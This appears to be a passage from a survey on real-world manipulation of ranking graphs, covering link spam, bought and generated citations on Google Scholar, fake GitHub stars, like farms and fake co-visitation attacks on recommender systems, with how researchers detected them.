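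Google released spam updates in March, June, August and September 2026, according to Daily Pakistan's *Google's New Spam Update to Shake Up Search Rankings Worldwide* (2026). Neither the June nor the September update targeted link spam, as Search Engine Roundtable's *Google September 2026 Spam Update Is Done Rolling Out* (2026) reports. Google would not say what share of searches either update affected. Its automated systems run all the time, so it may still have acted against links without announcing it. People can report paid links, but a Google employee quoted in Search Engine Roundtable's *Why Google Seems To Not Penalize Sites After Paid Backlink Reports* said the company uses the reports to improve its algorithms and does not act on each one.

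In *A reminder on qualifying links and our link spam update* (2021), Google stated that it had greatly reduced the effectiveness of link spam over two decades. It gave no figures, and it has an interest in discouraging spammers. In an earlier version of its policy, Google confirmed that links are a factor in judging a page's relevance, but did not say how much they count. If a page rises in the rankings after its owner buys links, the cause may be new text on the page, a competitor's decline or a change in Google's algorithm. The trade in links does not prove that bought links work, since buyers cannot separate these causes any better than researchers can.

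In May 2026, Google extended its spam policies to AI Overviews and AI Mode, which answer searches with AI-written text. Google evidently expects people to try to manipulate these answers, as researchers have done with knowledge graphs, but the policy doesn't show how often people try.

### Bought and invented citations

Citations are easier to study because anyone can read a paper's reference list. In *Google Scholar is manipulatable*, Ibrahim, Liu and colleagues (2024) investigated Google Scholar, a search engine for academic work that gives each researcher a profile with a citation count. They surveyed ten leading universities, but only 574 of the more than 30,000 people they contacted replied. Of the respondents who considered citations when judging candidates, more than 60% got them mainly from Google Scholar.

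Ibrahim and colleagues searched about 1.6 million profiles for sudden jumps in citations and found 114 with highly irregular patterns. They compared five of these authors with similar researchers. One of the five received citations from ten papers that all cited the same 45 works. Scopus, a more selective database, lacked 96% of the citations that Google Scholar listed for the five authors in their peak years, compared with 43% for the similar researchers. Of the 50 papers that cited the five authors most heavily, 18 listed the authors' works as references but never mentioned them in the text.

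This is strong circumstantial evidence, but it does not prove that anyone paid. Ibrahim and colleagues therefore invented an author and bought 50 citations from a company linked to one of the suspicious profiles. The citations cost $300 and took 33 to 40 days to arrive, according to a summary on the Canadian site CEF-CFR. They came from five papers, some of which also contained blocks of identical citations to other authors, who were probably customers too.

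Ibrahim and colleagues made an invented author prominent without buying citations. They had ChatGPT write 20 papers that cited only the invented author's own work, and uploaded them to sites that host papers without peer review. Google Scholar then listed the author as the 36th most cited researcher on "Fake News", with 380 citations, although some of the cited papers did not exist.

Such groups do well because Google Scholar counts all citations equally. If 20 papers all cite one another, they produce 20 × 19 = 380 citations. PageRank would give each of them only the average score if no outside paper cited them and every paper in the database cited at least one other. The rank stability of link counts doesn't protect against this, because it assumes a fixed number of changes, and someone who can generate papers with almost no effort can make as many changes as they like.

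In *The Google Scholar Experiment*, Delgado López-Cózar, Robinson-García and Torres-Salinas (2013) had already used false papers to inflate citation counts. Richardson (2025), in *Google Scholar is (still) doing nothing about citation manipulation*, found no sign of countermeasures almost a year after manipulated citations made a cat named Larry the most cited cat on the site.

Ibrahim and colleagues propose finding suspicious profiles with the c²-index, the largest number n such that n papers each cite a researcher at least n times. The five suspicious authors scored between 23 and 45 on Google Scholar. In another database, 99% of researchers with at least 100 citations scored 12 or less. Some Nobel laureates scored above 40, but citations from papers that each cited them many times made up only a small share of their totals.

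The index detects manipulation only when individual papers each contain many citations to the same author. Five papers cannot produce a c²-index above 5, so a purchase like the researchers' own would hardly stand out on an established author's profile. A seller could place one citation in each of 50 papers without raising the index above 1. According to *Citation manipulation is on the rise*, a blog post from the publishers' association ALPSP, sellers now offer packages of 10, 25 or 50 citations.

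People can add false citations to an article's metadata, the machine-readable description that databases use, without adding them to the article itself. LLRX's *When scientific citations go rogue* (2024) describes these "sneaked references". One author gained 1,564 citations this way and three journals gained 826, 537 and 428, according to Retraction Watch's *How thousands of invisible citations sneak into papers* (2023). Comparing the metadata with the article exposes the false edges. ASBMB Today later reported that the metadata had apparently been corrected.

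Often nobody can tell who created a false citation. Retraction Watch's *A citation alert led researchers to a network of fake articles* describes papers that seem designed to inflate citation counts. Nobody knows who uploaded them, and the researchers who gained most deny any involvement. False citations can also be accidents, such as references to papers that do not exist, which usually benefit nobody. ALPSP reports that in the first seven weeks of 2026, one paper in 277 had at least one fabricated reference, probably because authors had used language models.

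### Stars, likes and followers

On GitHub, a website where programmers publish software in repositories, users can give a repository a star. This adds an edge from the user's account to the repository, and many programmers use the number of stars to choose software. He, Kapravelos and colleagues (2024), in *Six Million (Suspected) Fake Stars on GitHub*, searched 326 million stars from July 2019 to December 2024 for two patterns:

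- An account gives one star and does almost nothing else.
- At least 50 accounts act as a group, and each of at least ten repositories gets 25 or more stars from the group within 30 days.

He et al. found 6.0 million suspected fake stars on GitHub. Fake accounts also star popular repositories to look genuine, so a fake star does not prove that the repository's owner bought it. He et al. therefore counted only repositories that received more than 50 fake stars in a single month, where those made up more than half of that month's new stars and fake stars made up more than a tenth of the repository's total. This left 18,617 repositories.

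By January 2025, 90% of the flagged repositories had disappeared from GitHub, compared with 5% of a random sample, which suggests that most of the detections were right. The names of the deleted repositories often promised pirated software, game cheats or cryptocurrency bots, and many were probably traps that installed malware. Others promoted AI or blockchain projects.

Few of the campaigns brought much visibility. Only 78 of the repositories appeared on GitHub's Trending page in the archive that He and colleagues used, which covers just five programming languages. They credit GitHub's algorithm with filtering out the rest. Another possible reason is that many vanished before they could become popular, since 84% of the repositories were active for less than ten days.

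He and colleagues also estimated whether fake stars attract real ones. The table shows the percentage change in a repository's new real stars associated with 1% more stars of each kind, with other measured factors held constant.

| Stars gained | Real stars | Fake stars |
|---|---|---|
| One month earlier | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Two months earlier | +0.15 | +0.03 |
| Total up to three months earlier | +0.10 | −0.05 |

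Fake stars were followed by a small, brief gain and then a loss. As He and colleagues acknowledge, this does not show that the stars caused either change. Inexperienced owners may be more likely both to buy stars and to lose users' interest. Owners who buy stars may also advertise in other ways in the same month, which could explain the early gain.

Their program also found 81% of the repositories in a known malware campaign. But somebody had already exposed that campaign, and experience with Facebook suggests that the program may miss far more of the better-hidden ones. Facebook used programs such as CopyCatch to find accounts that liked similar pages at about the same time, according to *Combating Fraud in Online Social Networks* (2015). He and colleagues also used CopyCatch for their group pattern. *Measuring, Characterizing, and Detecting Facebook Like Farms* (2017) tested this kind of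 method on 3,670 accounts from six businesses that sell likes, plus 1,408 ordinary accounts. For one seller, only 47% of the accounts that the method flagged were fake. That seller's accounts also liked popular pages, as ordinary users do. Figures on detected fraud therefore describe careless sellers better than careful ones.

Some manipulated links come from genuine accounts. Researchers at the Max Planck Institute for Software Systems (MPI-SWS) analysed the links of more than 40,000 spam accounts on Twitter (MPI-SWS, *Understanding linking strategies of spammers in Twitter*). Most of the spammers' links came from a small share of users who follow back anyone who follows them, to gain followers themselves (MPI-SWS, *Understanding spammer infiltration in social networks and defending against collusion attacks*). *Nepotistic Relationships in Twitter and their Impact on Rank Prestige Algorithms*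 (2010) puts the number of these users at about 100,000.

A spammer controls only the links from their own account, but the users they link to may link back. Experiments with a fixed budget of edge flips leave out these responses. The spammers wanted an audience for their messages, and the followers they gained also raised the spammers' position in link-based rankings. The MPI-SWS researchers proposed a method that starts from known spammers, instead of trusted nodes, and lowers the scores of users who connect to spammers.

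### Fake co-visits in recommender systems

Many websites show a list of items under a heading such as "people who viewed this also viewed". They can compute it from a co-visitation graph, in which the weight w_ij of an edge is the number of times that users visited both item i and item j. Yang and Gong, in *Fake Co-visitation Injection Attacks to Recommender Systems*, give the similarity formula that YouTube had published:

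s_ij = w_ij / (w_i w_j)

where w_i and w_j are the items' total numbers of visits. For a viewer of video i, this ranks every other video j by the share of its views that came together with a view of i. Suppose a rival has 10,000 views, 200 of them together with i, a share of 2%. A target with 1,000 views and none in common with i needs only 21 fake co-visits to overtake it, because 21/1,021 is just above 2%. YouTube limited this advantage by excluding videos with very few views.

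In a 2017 paper, Yang and Gong tested the attack on YouTube, eBay, Amazon, Yelp and LinkedIn. They kept the tests small and reported them to the companies. On YouTube, a single computer generated up to about 2,400 fake co-visits every twelve hours. Within three weeks, 20 randomly chosen videos each appeared, on average, on the recommendation lists of more than 200 other videos. On Yelp, targets appeared on the lists of more than 20 restaurants on average.

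This is better evidence of cause and effect than the studies of fake stars or web links, because the researchers chose the targets and created the edges themselves. They did not track a comparison group of untouched videos, but randomly chosen videos are unlikely to reach so many selected lists by chance.

Yang and Gong also tried to remove items from lists. They could not delete genuine co-visits, so they added fake ones between the item the list belonged to and the target's competitors. If the target is first on a list of nine, nine other items have to outrank it before it drops off. Demoting an item therefore took more fake co-visits than promoting one.

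Attackers who could see items' view counts did better than those who had to estimate them. In a simulation, showing the counts only in ranges of 2,000 reduced the attack's effect by about 40%.

Fraudsters have used a similar method on Taobao, a Chinese online marketplace. *Group-based Fraud Detection Network on e-Commerce Platforms* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2023) describes organised groups that click on both a low-quality product and popular ones, so that Taobao recommends the low-quality product to customers of the popular ones. *Online E-Commerce Fraud* reports that merchants also use fake visits and purchases to raise products in search results.

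Yu and colleagues detect such groups by looking for dense parts of the graph, where every customer has clicked on at least α products and every product has clicks from at least β customers. Their program combines this pattern with customer and product data and known examples of fraud. Its F1 score for finding fake clicks was at least 13.83% higher than those of earlier methods, but they did not measure how many sales the clicks produced. People fake co-visits on Taobao, and fake co-visits changed recommendations on YouTube and other sites, but how much real fraudsters profit is unknown.

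### How real attackers differ from those in experiments

The manipulators in these cases wanted rank, recommendations or higher counts, whereas most laboratory attacks on graph neural networks try to cause wrong labels. The difference is real, but the choice of cases exaggerates it. Google defines link spam partly by its aim of manipulating rankings, and researchers who look only for inflated star or citation counts cannot find manipulation with other aims. If someone adds false transactions to make an account look creditworthy, the evidence probably stays in a bank's private records. These cases show that manipulation for rank is common, but they can't be used to estimate its share of all manipulation.

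To keep their rank, manipulators may also need fraud detectors to misclassify their accounts. Fake accounts star popular repositories or like popular pages to look genuine, and some fraudsters on Taobao rate ordinary products for the same reason. Research on misclassification is therefore relevant, even though the final aim is popularity.

The laboratory attacks on rankings are not much closer to practice. Hosseini and colleagues assumed an attacker who lowers a paper's rank by deleting its edges, but none of the manipulators described here deleted a rival's links. The closest case is the "lost references" that Retraction Watch mentions, which appear in an article but not in its metadata. Whoever supplies metadata can omit references only from the articles they supply. An outsider who wants to lower a rival's rank will usually have to promote the rival's competitors, as Yang and Gong did.

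New nodes, by contrast, are easy to add. Spammers create web pages and accounts, and a language model can write papers. Link farms and node-injection attacks fit these conditions better than Metattack, which mostly adds edges between existing nodes. To add a citation between two existing papers, an attacker would have to change a published reference list or its metadata.

Experiments and real manipulation also differ in their edit budgets. An experiment may allow edits to 5% of all edges and spread them over the whole graph. The suspected fake stars were less than 2% of all stars on GitHub, but they were concentrated on a few repositories. One malware repository had 111 stars, of which at least 109 were probably fake. Nettack's budget is similarly small for the graph but large for the target. Unlike Nettack, however, real manipulators usually add edges to their own page or product.

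Experiments usually measure an attack on a graph that nobody repairs. Real operators delete accounts and cancel links, though not always completely. Authorea, one of the sites that hosted the invented author's papers, removed them after two weeks, but Google Scholar continued to count their citations. For the five suspicious authors, 32% of the citing papers were no longer on the sites that had hosted them, but Google Scholar still counted those citations.
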